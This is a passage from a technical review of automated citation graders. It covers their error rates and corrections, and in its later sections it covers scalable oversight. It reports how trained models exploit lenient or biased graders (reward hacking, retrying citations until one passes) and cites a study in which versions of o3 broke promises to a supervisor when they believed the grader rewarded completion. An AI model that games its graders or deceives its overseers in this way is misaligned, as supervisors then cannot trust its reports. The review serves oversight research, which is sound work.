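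*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) found a much larger imbalance in a different task. Fourteen language models judged feedback that other models had written on 366 faulty student programs. Most judges accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. They had to decide whether advice about code was correct without a source passage to check it against, so the figures don't apply to citations.

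A grader with a high false acceptance rate can still make a system look worse than it is. On one set of answers to search questions, Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B accepted 25% of unsupported claims and rejected 19% of supported ones. Human annotators found only 3.6% of Llama-2-70B's claims to be unsupported, but the grader marked 26% as unsupported. Because nearly all the claims were supported, false rejections far outnumbered false acceptances.

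GPT-4-turbo and MiniCheck-RoBERTa had almost the same balanced accuracy on a set of dialogue summaries, about 69%, but they erred in opposite directions. For one summarising system, annotators found an unsupported claim in 49% of summaries, while GPT-4-turbo found one in 19% and MiniCheck-RoBERTa in 79%.

It makes sense to treat systematic leniency as a property of a particular grader, with its prompt and cut-off, on a particular kind of evidence. If many graders share a leniency, it is most likely towards claims that borrow the source's wording. The evidence doesn't show that automated graders in general are lenient. Four of the five graders in the SciFact comparison leaned towards rejection, and wrong labels account for some of the apparent leniency in other studies.

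### Working back to the true rate

If a developer knows a grader's two rates, simple algebra can correct the share of citations it reports as supported. Let $s$ be the true share. The grader accepts some of the supported citations correctly and some of the unsupported ones by mistake, so the apparent share $a$ is

$$a = s\cdot\text{TPR} + (1-s)(1-\text{TNR}).$$

Solving for $s$ gives

$$s = \frac{a + \text{TNR} - 1}{\text{TPR} + \text{TNR} - 1}.$$

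*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces this formula to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen. Medical researchers use the formula to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test.

Suppose a research assistant produces 1,000 citations, of which 700 are supported, and the two most extreme graders from the SciFact comparison check them.

| | AttrScore-3B | DeBERTa-NLI |
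|---|---|---|
| Supported citations accepted (of 700) | 630 | 175 |
| Unsupported citations accepted (of 300) | 138 | 9 |
| Apparent share supported | 77% | 18% |

The formula recovers the right answer from both:

$$\frac{0.768 + 0.54 - 1}{0.90 + 0.54 - 1} = 0.70, \qquad \frac{0.184 + 0.97 - 1}{0.25 + 0.97 - 1} = 0.70.$$

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show when the raw figure is too high and when it is too low. The two kinds of error cancel out when the true share is

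$$\frac{1-\text{TNR}}{2-\text{TPR}-\text{TNR}}.$$

The grader overstates support when a system's true share of good citations is below a certain point, and understates it when the share is above that point. For AttrScore-3B the point is 82%, so it would make a system with 70% good citations look better than it is and a system with 95% look worse. For DeBERTa-NLI the point is about 4%, so this grader understates support for almost any system.

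The corrected figure is less precise than it looks, because the two rates are themselves estimates from a labelled sample. If the grader has checked a very large number of new citations, the variance of the corrected share is roughly

$$\frac{(1-s)^2\,\dfrac{\text{TNR}(1-\text{TNR})}{m_0} + s^2\,\dfrac{\text{TPR}(1-\text{TPR})}{m_1}}{(\text{TPR}+\text{TNR}-1)^2},$$

where $m_0$ and $m_1$ are the numbers of unsupported and supported claims in the labelled sample. With SciFact's 71 and 137, the 95% margin on the 70% estimate is about 11 points for AttrScore-3B and 24 for DeBERTa-NLI. If people labelled 208 of the system's own citations and ignored the grader, the margin would be only 6 points.

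Lee, Zeng and colleagues made the same comparison on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two chatbot answers. For all seven judges they tested, using the human labels directly gave a more precise estimate than using them to correct the judge. Their formula implies that if a judge's two rates are equal, both must be at least 85% for the correction to be more precise, even in the most favourable case. The correction is most useful when the labels already exist and a developer wants to reuse them for many systems.

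### When the error rates change

Reusing labels is safe only if the grader's true positive and true negative rates stay the same. The true share of supported citations can change, because the formula makes no assumption about it. But the true negative rate depends on how hard the unsupported citations are to reject.

Suppose the 300 unsupported citations in the example are harder than SciFact's, and AttrScore-3B's true negative rate falls from 0.54 to 0.30 without anyone noticing. It now accepts 210 of them, so the apparent share is 84%. The developer still uses 0.54 in the formula:

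$$\frac{0.84 + 0.54 - 1}{0.90 + 0.54 - 1} = 0.86.$$

The true share is still 70%, so the "corrected" figure is further from the truth than the raw one.

Goo and colleagues' results show more clearly that a grader's error rates on one dataset may not hold on another. DeBERTa-NLI accepted only 25% of supported claims on SciFact, yet it accepted 82% of the research assistants' citations. If the SciFact rates applied, it couldn't accept more than 25% of any set of citations, and the formula would put the share of supported citations at about 360%. Its rates must be very different on the assistants' answers, perhaps because those sentences follow their sources more closely than SciFact's claims do. Goo and colleagues attribute much of the high rates of unsupported citations that strict graders report to false rejections. They may well be right, but we can't use the SciFact figure to estimate how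 many there were.

An impossible result can also come from sampling error. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the formula to estimate how often reviewers of scientific papers make similar comments, and set any negative estimate to zero. This is reasonable for a value slightly below zero, but a developer who cut 360% to 100% would hide the evidence that the rates were wrong. The formula also fails if the grader gives every citation the same verdict. In one part of *Catching One in Five* (2026), a judge monitoring customer transactions flagged no defects, so no correction could recover the true defect rate from its verdicts.

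Comparing two systems is even riskier, because the grader may detect one system's mistakes more easily than the other's. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that the correction divides any such mismatch by TPR + TNR − 1, so a weak grader magnifies it. For DeBERTa-NLI on SciFact, that value is 0.22, which would turn a 2-point error in the acceptance rate into a 9-point error.

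In Fiedler's example, which uses biology exam questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The raw verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. The judge was much worse at spotting Gemma's wrong answers than Qwen's.

Fiedler got better results from a method called PPI++, which starts from human labels on the system being tested:

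$$\hat{s} = \bar{y} + \lambda\,(a - a_{\text{lab}}).$$

Here $\bar{y}$ is the share of labelled citations that people accept, $a_{\text{lab}}$ is the share of those citations that the grader accepts, and $a$ is the grader's acceptance rate on the full set. The weight $\lambda$ shrinks towards zero if the grader is poor, leaving only the human estimate. In the biology test, PPI++ put Gemma ahead, although by about 15 points instead of 4.8. Unlike the other formula, PPI++ needs fresh labels for each system.

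How developers choose which citations to label also matters. *LLMpedia* (2026) checked its judge on 99 claims, 33 from each of the judge's three verdicts. People marked 37 of the claims as supported, compared with the judge's 33, so the judge seems slightly strict on this sample. But only about 1% of all the claims were refuted, compared with a third of the sample, so developers would have to scale each group to its real size before they could tell whether the overall figure is too high or too low.

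### Moving the cut-off

If a grader returns a score, a developer can choose a cut-off that balances the errors. Godbole and Jia tried this on RAGTruth, a dataset of answers from six language models. They set the cut-off using one model's labelled claims, then estimated the share of unsupported claims in the other five models' answers. They also tested the correction formula, which they call "adjusted counts". The table gives the average error in percentage points across all six choices of labelled model.

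| Task | No adjustment | Formula | Cut-off that balances errors | Cut-off with the best balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries (CNN/DM) | 3.9 | 15.3 | 1.9 | 14.8 |
| Recent news | 3.0 | 10.5 | 2.3 | 10.2 |
| Search questions | 14.4 | 7.2 | 3.4 | 20.2 |
| Yelp business data | 15.4 | 26.9 | 6.0 | 19.3 |

Balancing the errors helped on all four tasks, but the formula helped on only one, mainly because there were too few unsupported claims. Under 1% of GPT-3.5-turbo's claims in the CNN/DM set were unsupported, so the false acceptance rate was estimated from only a few examples, and the formula's average error after calibrating on that model was 66 points. Godbole and Jia advise against calibrating on the system that makes the fewest mistakes. With the four weaker models as the labelled set, the formula did better than making no adjustment in 11 of 16 cases.

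The last column shows a risk of tuning a grader for a leaderboard. The cut-off with the best balanced accuracy is chosen as if supported and unsupported claims were equally common, which they were not in RAGTruth.

A balanced cut-off doesn't make individual verdicts more reliable, since it works by letting false acceptances offset false rejections. It can also stop working when the system being graded gets worse. Suppose 90% of citations are supported, and the grader rejects 5% of those and accepts 45% of the rest. Both kinds of error affect 4.5% of all citations, so the grader correctly reports 90%. If the true share falls to 50%, the same grader reports 70%.

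### Using several judges

A developer with several judges can also change the voting rule. In the programming study by Jain and colleagues, a simple majority rejected only 19% of the invalid feedback, because most judges accepted nearly everything. Under a *minority veto*, a small number of judges is enough to reject an item. When 4 of the 14 judges were enough, the panel rejected 31% of the invalid feedback and still accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback. Across six labelled systems, the largest error in the estimated share of valid feedback fell from 4.8 points to 2.8. Jain and colleagues chose the threshold of 4 using the same six systems, so the results on new ones could be worse.

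No voting rule can catch an error that every judge misses, and all 14 judges missed over a quarter of the invalid feedback. A veto also suits only lenient panels. If citation judges already reject many good citations, a veto will lead to even more good citations being rejected.

Jain and colleagues' second method applies the correction formula to many systems and judges at once. For system $i$ and judge $j$, the expected acceptance rate is

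$$a_{ij} = s_i\,\text{TPR}_j + (1-s_i)(1-\text{TNR}_j).$$

With 14 systems and 14 judges, there are 196 observed acceptance rates and 42 unknowns. A regression estimates the unknowns by fitting the observed rates, with a penalty for departing from the human labels where these exist. Without labels, the largest error was 15.8 points, because a high acceptance rate can mean either a good system or a lenient judge. Labels for one system reduced the error to about that of the best veto. With five labelled systems, the average error on the sixth was 1.2 points.

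That is a good result, though the task was easier than it sounds. The true shares of valid feedback for the six systems lie between 86.5% and 95.4%, so guessing the average of the other five for each system would have given an error of about 2.3 points. The method also assumes that each judge's two rates are the same for every system, which was not true in Fiedler's biology test.

### Guaranteeing a catch rate

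All these methods aim at a correct total. A reader who wants to avoid bad citations needs the grader to flag the right ones, and Goo and colleagues offer a guarantee for this based on *conformal prediction*. The developer collects $n$ citations that people have labelled as unsupported, runs the grader on them and sorts its support scores from lowest to highest. For a target catch rate $C$, the threshold is the score in position

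$$k = \lceil (n+1)\,C \rceil,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. The system then flags every new citation that scores at or below the threshold.

The proof assumes that a new unsupported citation is of the same kind as the $n$ old ones, so its score is equally likely to fall in any of the $n+1$ possible positions among them. The chance that it falls at or below position $k$ is therefore at least $k/(n+1)$, which is at least $C$. With 25 examples and a target of 90%, $k$ is 24 and the guaranteed rate is 24/26, or 92%. Goo and colleagues measured 92% in this case, compared with 85% from simply using the 90th percentile of the scores. With fewer than nine examples, the rule can guarantee 90% only by flagging everything.

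The guarantee holds on average over many possible calibration sets, so a system calibrated on one unlucky set can miss the target. It also doesn't limit how many good citations the system flags by mistake, so a poor grader can meet any target if people are willing to review enough citations.

The proof assumes that new unsupported citations resemble the ones used for calibration. Goo and colleagues calibrated AttrScore-3B on QASA, a set of questions about research papers, and used other passages from the same paper as unsupported evidence. These passages are easy to reject. Their support scores averaged 0.20, compared with 0.50 for SciFact's refuted claims.

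| Threshold | Caught among QASA's easy passages | Caught among SciFact's refuted claims |
|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | 90% | 37% |
| 0.47 | 94% | 44% |
| 0.63 | 98% | 61% |

If 50 of 1,000 citations are unsupported, a 90% catch rate misses about 5 of them and a 37% catch rate misses more than 30. With only 71 refuted claims, the 37% could be anything from 26% to 48%, but even 48% is far below the target. Goo and colleagues regard these claims as close to the hardest case and expect real bad citations to fall somewhere in between. They did not measure the catch rate for on-topic evidence that neither supports nor refutes the claim.

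Raising the threshold to 0.83 restores a 90% catch rate on the refuted claims, but it also flags about 46% of the research assistants' citations, compared with 3% to 6% at the original threshold. SciFact's supported claims also have an average score of 0.83, so a threshold that high will flag many good citations. The developer needs a better grader, since calibration can't make this one separate refuted claims from supported ones.

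To recalibrate for a new system, Goo and colleagues recommend labelling at least 200 of its flagged citations. Taken literally, this can't fix a threshold that is too low. Every flagged citation scores at or below the current threshold, so a new threshold based on those scores can't be higher. The sample has to include citations that the grader accepted, and this takes many labels. If one citation in 20 is unsupported, finding 25 unsupported ones means labelling about 500.

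Making hard examples artificially would take less work, but an attempt to do so in *Is this Citation on Point?* failed. A language model made subtle changes to passages so that they would no longer support the legal proposition, but human reviewers found that it had often altered text with no bearing on the proposition. Another option is to adjust the threshold as the mix of easy and hard cases changes. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) tested such a method on detecting false statements by language models, and the method's catch rate varied less than that of the standard method. The adaptive method would presumably still need some hard cases in the calibration set.

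## What lenient graders would mean for training and scalable oversight

Every correction in the previous section needs people to read some of the citations. *Scalable oversight* is the supervision of AI output that people can't check in full, with the help of other AI systems. Citation grading is a simple case of it, and one argument says that leniency towards neutral evidence would undermine it:

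1. When work is too large to read, oversight rests on graders' verdicts that the evidence supports the claims.
2. These graders accept neutral evidence more often than chance error would explain.
3. Training or selection against a grader favours outputs that exploit this.
4. Further layers of grading don't catch the problem, because the graders share the fault.

If all four premises are true, supervisors will see well-supported work where the evidence is only compatible with the claims. Much of the evidence for the premises comes from tasks other than citation checking:

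| Premise | Citation and entailment graders | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Oversight rests on graders | Shown: developers already use them as rewards | Not needed |
| 2. Graders favour neutral evidence | Mixed: true of some graders only | Judges often credit text that is merely on topic |
| 3. Training exploits this | Inferred, apart from one remark about copying | Shown for judges with predictable errors |
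| 4. More graders don't help | Partly shown: errors are correlated, but many lean away from support | Shown in part: strong correlation, but better judges catch a lot |

### Why nobody reads the citations

Premise 1 is most likely to hold in training, where people read very little of the output. *DR Tulu* trained its research agent on about 9,000 questions, with GPT-4.1-mini scoring several answers to each. According to Leung and colleagues, GopherCite, a 2022 system by Menick and colleagues, used the support model's yes-or-no verdict as the reward, so a neutral quotation that the model accepted as support earned as much as a supporting one. Self-RAG, a later system, used examples from an LLM judge to train the language model to write its own verdict on each passage while composing the answer.

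Finished reports are also getting too long to check by hand. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested 14 language models on research questions that required web searches. An LLM judge checked whether each cited page was on topic and whether it supported the claim. For the 11 commercial models, at least 80% of citations were on topic, but only 39% to 77% passed the support check. The researchers then varied how many tool calls, such as searches, two of the models could make.

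| Tool calls | GPT-5.4: on topic | GPT-5.4: supported | Claude Opus 4.6: on topic | Claude Opus 4.6: supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 78.6% | 100% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 99.0% | 45.9% | 92.3% | 74.4% |
| 50 | 96.5% | 38.0% | 98.0% | 61.2% |
| 150 | 99.2% | 16.7% | 100% | 57.9% |

As searches got longer, relevance barely changed but support fell, as one would expect if neutral evidence were accumulating. The figures for two tool calls may come from very few citations, since 11 out of 14 would give 78.6%. The framework also applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, which may make some citations look worse than they are.

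A grader's approvals become less reliable as the share of supported citations falls, even if its error rates don't change. Suppose a grader accepts 90% of supported citations and 10% of unsupported ones. If it approves 78.6% of all citations, the correction formula implies that about 2% of those approved are unsupported. If it approves 16.7%, about 55% of those approved are unsupported. A supervisor who trusted each approval in the second case would be wrong more often than right, even if the grader had no special bias towards neutral evidence.

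A supervisor who reads 100 randomly chosen approvals can still estimate the share of bad ones to within about 10 percentage points, whatever errors the grader makes. Premise 1 is therefore too strong as a claim about overall quality. But it is right about individual verdicts, and a training run needs a verdict on every answer.

### Leniency or ordinary error

Random errors would affect all unsupported citations equally. Premise 2 is that graders mistake neutral, on-topic evidence for support more often than they do other unsupported citations. This is true of only some graders, depending on the scoring rule, the training data and the prompt.

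An LLM judge can reject many on-topic sources. At 150 tool calls, the judge in Onweller and colleagues' study rated nearly all of GPT-5.4's sources relevant but failed more than four-fifths of them on support. Its instructions weren't especially strict. They told it to pass facts that were "supported or consistent", but to fail facts that were absent from the source.

The best evidence on shared errors in inference also counts at least slightly against the premise that graders mistake neutral evidence for support. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine LLM judges 1,000 MultiNLI pairs, each labelled by 100 people as entailment, neutral or contradiction. On 51 pairs, all nine judges disagreed with the majority label. About half of their wrong answers on those pairs were "contradiction", although only 16.5% of the 1,000 pairs had that label. A citation grader that mistakes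 neutral evidence for contradiction still rejects the citation.

Some leniency in training comes from the judge's instructions rather than its errors. The citation recall prompt in *DEEPRUBRIC* defines a statement as "fully supported" if most of its information comes from the snippet, although it adds that the parts should be almost identical. A judge that followed this prompt perfectly could still give full marks to a statement with one small invented detail.

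The argument needs only a grader that usually accepts some recognisable kind of neutral evidence as support, and a grader that is strict on average may still do this. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of automated rewards, mostly in mathematics, and concluded that the structure of a grader's errors matters more than their rate. Average leniency is therefore a poor guide to how much harm a grader would do in training.

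### Trying again until something passes

Selection can exploit even random errors. Suppose a research assistant has written a claim that no source supports, and it tries eight on-topic but neutral passages as citations. If the grader accepts each one independently with probability 0.1, the chance that at least one passes is

$$1 - (1-0.1)^8 = 1 - 0.9^8 \approx 0.57.$$

With a stricter grader that accepts 3% of neutral passages, the chance is still 22%.

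Letting an assistant try several passages per claim can greatly increase the share of bad citations in a report. Suppose a report makes 100 claims, of which 70 have a good source and 30 have none, and the grader accepts 90% of good citations and 10% of neutral ones. With one citation per claim, the grader accepts 63 good citations and 3 neutral ones, so about 5% of the accepted citations are bad. If the assistant can try eight passages for each of the 30 unsourced claims, the grader accepts a citation for about 17 of them, and the share of bad citations rises to 21%. Goo and colleagues' repair filter creates this risk even if no one intends to cheat, because it looks for another passage whenever a check fails.

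Like the earlier calculation for long sources, the 57% assumes independent errors, and correlated errors would bring it closer to 10%. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) found substantial dependence among one checker's errors on answers to the same question, although differences in difficulty may explain part of it. Gupta and Joshi report a correlation of 0.53 for groups of eight answers to mathematics problems. If errors on neutral citations were equally correlated, the beta-binomial, a standard model of correlated votes, would put the chance at about 23%, which is still more than double the rate for a single try.

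Some developers limit the number of citations. *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (2026), a training method for systems that write and answer peer reviews, penalises outputs with more than 3.5 citations per source. This discourages padding the final text with citations, but a supervisor would need a log of failed attempts to catch an assistant that tried eight passages and kept the one that passed.

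### What a model learns from its grader

Training differs from selection because the model itself changes. A common method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the model write a group of answers to the same question and compares each answer's reward $r_i$ with the others:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

Training makes answers with a positive $A_i$ more likely and answers with a negative $A_i$ less likely. If all the rewards in a group are equal, the model learns nothing from that group.

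Suppose the model answers a question eight times and cites neutral evidence every time. The independent 10% grader rejects all eight answers in 43% of such groups, and the model learns nothing from those groups. In practically all the others, the grader accepts some of the bad citations and rejects the rest, so everything the model learns from these questions comes from the grader's mistakes. If the grader accepts exactly one answer, for example, that answer gets an $A_i$ of 2.65 and the other seven get −0.38.

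If a grader usually accepts one kind of neutral passage as supporting evidence, a model trained on its grades can learn to cite that kind of passage. If the grader's errors are random, the wrongly accepted answers have nothing in common that the model could learn to repeat, and their effects on training largely cancel out.

For random errors, Gupta and Joshi show that the strength of the training signal is proportional to TPR + TNR − 1, the same quantity that the correction formula divides by. On SciFact, this was 0.44 for AttrScore-3B and 0.22 for the much stricter DeBERTa-NLI. If their errors were random, the lenient grader would provide the stronger training signal. But false rejections and false acceptances don't have quite the same effect on training. In one of the surveyed experiments, on writing code, the value was 0.3 in both conditions, but a model trained with mostly false rejections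 scored 16.0 and one trained with mostly false acceptances scored 14.6, compared with 20.8 for error-free rewards.

Errors that the model can reproduce do much more damage. In an experiment on arithmetic problems, researchers made the checker accept any answer containing a certain word, and the share of problems solved on the first attempt fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. When the word worked only half the time, the model didn't learn to rely on it. Gupta and Joshi report that the damage depended on how much reward the trick earned and how often the model used it before training. For citations, those two factors may have opposite effects. Research agents already cite plenty of neutral evidence, but if a grader rejects nine neutral passages out of ten, citing them earns little reward.

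*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a testbed for planting biases in an LLM judge and checking whether models learn to exploit them during training. Gupta and Joshi cover experiments of this kind in which models exploited six of eight planted biases, after 68 to 478 training steps.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied judges with only their natural errors. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions. A judge checked each answer against a list of criteria, such as mentioning a particular fact, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria it credited. Three leading models that were not used in the training checked the judge's work.

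GPT-4o-mini, the weaker of the two judges, didn't look very lenient before training. Compared with the majority vote of the three leading models, it wrongly credited 10.3% of the medical criteria and wrongly withheld credit for 6.8%. Every 25 steps during training, the researchers examined the criteria that the judge had just begun to credit. The weighted share of these criteria that all three leading models rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. The starting levels may partly reflect judgements that flip from one answer to the next, so the rise is the better evidence that training exploited the judge.

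The resulting model also lost a quarter of its gains on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, after step 200. With a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the share of new credits that were wrong stayed at 15–21% in medicine and 19–28% in science, with no upward trend.

The errors resemble those seen in citation grading. Mahmoud and colleagues used a language model to sort 53,447 cases of wrongly given credit by cause. In 33% of them, the answer met one part of a criterion and missed another, much as the guitarist passage covers half of the Harrison claim. In 21%, the answer was merely on the right topic, and in 18% the judge inferred something the answer never stated. However, the judges were looking for content in an answer rather than evidence for a claim, and the researchers had the resources for only one training run per setting. The results make premise 3 plausible for citation graders,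 but the study didn't test a citation grader.

*DR Tulu* comes closest to direct evidence. It gives word-for-word copying of retrieved text, which raises citation precision, as an example of reward hacking that its changing rubrics can penalise. The source does support the copied text, so the grader isn't mistaking neutral evidence for support, but the example suggests that a citation reward can change how a model writes in unintended ways.

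A model might also learn a more general habit of doing whatever it believes the grader rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this *reward-seeking* in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model and a well-behaved one act alike whenever the grader rewards the right thing. The researchers therefore trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task and the developer's leadership prefers honesty, while in the other these preferences are swapped.

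They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. The model could finish a coding task only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

| Version of o3 | Broke promise: grader rewards completion | Broke promise: grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Beliefs about the grader had far more influence on the later version. If such a model came to believe that a citation grader accepts any compatible source, it might act on that belief without first finding the weakness by trial and error. It would also have no reason to cite carefully where no grader was checking. This is an inference, because Højmark and colleagues tested only coding and honesty tasks. Released models may also behave differently, because the models tested had no safety training.

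### Whether a second grader would notice

If two graders made independent mistakes, a second check would be very effective. Suppose each accepts 10% of neutral citations. Both would accept only 1%, so the second would catch nine out of ten of the first one's wrong acceptances. If their errors have correlation $\rho$, the chance that the second grader also accepts a neutral citation that the first one accepted is

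$$0.1 + 0.9\rho.$$

Several recent studies have measured $\rho$, and the table applies their figures to this example.

| Second grader | Correlation of errors | Bad acceptances that it also accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Fully independent | 0 | 10% |
| Another LLM judge, on neutral inference pairs | 0.34 | 41% |
| A leading model from another company, on preference tasks | 0.56 | 60% |
| The same judge asked again, on a preference task | 0.66 to 0.97 | 70% to 97% |

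The second row comes from Kohli's study, which is the closest to citation grading. Kohli converts the average correlation $\bar\rho$ among $n$ judges into a number of independent votes:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar\rho}.$$

The correlation between the nine judges' errors, $\bar\rho$, was 0.39 over all the pairs, which makes the judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. On neutral pairs alone, they were equivalent to 2.4, which implies a correlation of 0.34. All nine gave the same answer on 319 pairs and were wrong on 29 of those (9.1%). Independent judges would almost never be unanimously wrong. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made the errors slightly more correlated. But Kohli chose a third of the pairs because people disagreed strongly about them, so some of the answers counted as errors are really disputes. The correlation also covers every kind of mistake, including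 calling neutral evidence a contradiction.

The third row comes from *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026). GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 had to pick the better of two answers. They were right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

The last row comes from *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026), which tested majority votes over repeated answers from the same judge. For the smallest judge, accuracy was 46.3% with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. Panels that mixed model families also did worse than independent voting would predict.

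Premise 4 is still too strong. In the table, a different judge catches 40% to 59% of the first judge's bad acceptances, which is much less than 90% but well worth having. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment, other language models exposed the weak judge's mistakes. The two training judges made the same kinds of error in nearly the same proportions, but the weak one made about seven times as many, so a better grader helped a great deal even though it shared the weak one's faults.

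Training may also produce outputs that fool judges who took no part in it. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, models trained against judges that reason before answering also fooled the separate judge meant to evaluate them. The tasks were open-ended, such as creative writing, and had no source to check, so it's unclear how far the result applies to citations.

Mixing strong and weak judges makes errors more independent, but the weak judges are often wrong. Hossain and colleagues found an error correlation of only 0.07 between leading models and small open ones, and the small models were right only about two-thirds of the time. Given those accuracies, a small model would repeat around 43% of a leading model's mistakes and disagree with roughly a third of its correct verdicts. Giving less weight to judges with correlated errors was no better than a plain majority vote on eight datasets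 of claims and source documents.

### Strict graders and weak teachers

One objection to the whole argument is that graders are often too strict. In *Beyond Accuracy*, five LLM overseers reviewed restaurant recommendations that came with varying amounts of detail about the recommending assistant's checks. The most affected overseer's rate of wrong rejections rose from 58% with no account of the checks to 96% with the most elaborate one, although the rates for the two leading models hardly changed. The overseers caught at least 99% of bad recommendations at every level of detail.

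The evidence in that study always included a review showing what was wrong with the bad recommendation, so the study tested contradicting evidence rather than neutral evidence. But in one condition, the reviews didn't say which restaurant they were about, so they couldn't establish that a good recommendation was right. About 60% of the wrong rejections in that condition cited this problem. A citation grader would be right to reject a claim on such evidence, so the result is mildly encouraging about premise 2.

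Making graders stricter doesn't solve the problem in training. Strict graders reject many good citations, which slows learning, and they may still accept a recognisable kind of bad citation.

Another reply is that a model can outperform the one that labels its training data. Burns and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned strong models on labels from weaker ones, and the strong models usually did better than the weaker ones. Leung and colleagues cite this work as a reason to think that an imperfect judge needn't spoil training. Later studies of training with incorrect rewards support this view when the errors are random. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark after researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of its training questions, compared with 75.9% without errors, but that Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed 30%.

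The reply is weaker when the teacher's mistakes follow a pattern. In one surveyed study, training on wrong reference answers that a model had produced itself lowered accuracy steadily as the share of wrong answers grew. In another, judges that were at most 81% accurate made the model worse, while those that were at least 92% accurate improved it. A student can avoid its teacher's errors if the right rule is easier to learn than the errors are. But "cite something on the topic" is a much simpler rule than "cite something that establishes every part of the claim", so leniency towards neutral evidence may be a hard error for a student to avoid. None of the studies covered here tested this directly.

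*DR Tulu* shows that training with imperfect judges can work. Reinforcement learning raised the model's scores by 6 to 16 points on four research benchmarks, two of which include citation quality. Benchmarks of this type generally rely on LLM judges too, so some of the gains could reflect higher scores from the judges without better answers.

### Correcting the bias during training

A known bias is often easy to correct in an overall total. Correcting it in training is harder because each answer needs its own reward, and average error rates don't show which acceptances were wrong. According to Gupta and Joshi, methods that adjust the training signal to known error rates help when errors depend only on whether the answer is right. One such method failed on wrong labels that followed the model's own mistakes, even with the true error rates. Neither of the main methods has been tested on errors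 that a model can learn to trigger.

The error rates can also change as the model improves. One grader's true negative rate fell from 0.68 to 0.17 as the models it graded got stronger. That grader had no reference answer, so a citation grader may lose less accuracy because it can check the source. Developers would still have to keep measuring error rates on the model's latest outputs.

Retraining the grader helps with weaknesses developers know about. In one experiment, fine-tuning a judge on inputs that had fooled it cut the average number of false acceptances per training run from 655 to 42. But a new search still found inputs that the retrained judges accepted 9% to 31% of the time. For citations, near-misses like those in Qiu and colleagues' experiments are a natural source of training examples.

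Checks by a trusted grader also help, but they may have to be frequent. In the arithmetic experiment with planted errors, using a perfect checker on every tenth step turned a permanent stall into a delay, but preventing the worst collapse required one on every second step. Checking that often would be far too much reading for a person who has to read sources.

Mahmoud and colleagues offer a warning sign that takes fewer resources to measure. They have the model write answers with the grading criteria in view, then compare how probable those answers are with and without the criteria. The gap narrows as the model really learns to meet the criteria. Under the weak judge, the gap stopped narrowing partway through training while the reward kept rising, at about the point where the leading models' assessments stopped showing any improvement. A developer could stop training there, although nobody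 has yet tried this with a citation reward.

### An opponent who points out the gap

In *debate*, a proposed method of scalable oversight, two models argue opposite sides of a question in front of a judge. Some versions let them quote from a text that the judge hasn't read, and a program confirms that the quotations are real. Neutral evidence can pass that check, since the guitarist passage could be a genuine quotation. The opponent would have to point out that the passage never gives Harrison's age.

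Debate should work well against this error. An opponent can point out that the evidence doesn't support the claim, so the judge only has to recognise the gap rather than notice it unaided. The objection is short, and the judge can test it by rereading two sentences.

In a debate, the opponent's task is harder when the evidence is a whole book, because it can't quote a missing passage. The other side therefore has to quote a passage that provides the missing support, and if it can't, the judge should reject the claim. The opponent will also have a reason to object to good citations, so the judge must be able to dismiss bad objections. Otherwise, debate will only produce a stricter grader. If the judge keeps accepting neutral evidence after a fair objection, an opponent trained to win will learn to argue about something else.

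The experimental evidence from Yang and colleagues is thin, and it concerns choosing the better of two answers rather than checking quotations. They paired two judges for up to three rounds of rebuttal. When a small model, Qwen3-4B, debated the much stronger GLM-5.1, accuracy rose 24 points between the first round and the final decision, to 89.7%. GLM-5.1 alone scored 90.0%, so the debate did no better than the stronger judge alone. Pairs of similar ability gained at most 5 points. The researchers didn't record when the program failed to read a model's answer and substituted a default one, so they don't attribute even the large gains to the debate.

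A useful test would give a judge citations with known gaps and compare its verdicts with and without an opponent. It would also need good citations, to count how many the opponent persuades the judge to reject. The opponent would come from the same model family as the judge in some trials and from a different family in others. Comparing these trials would show whether a shared fault makes both miss the gaps.
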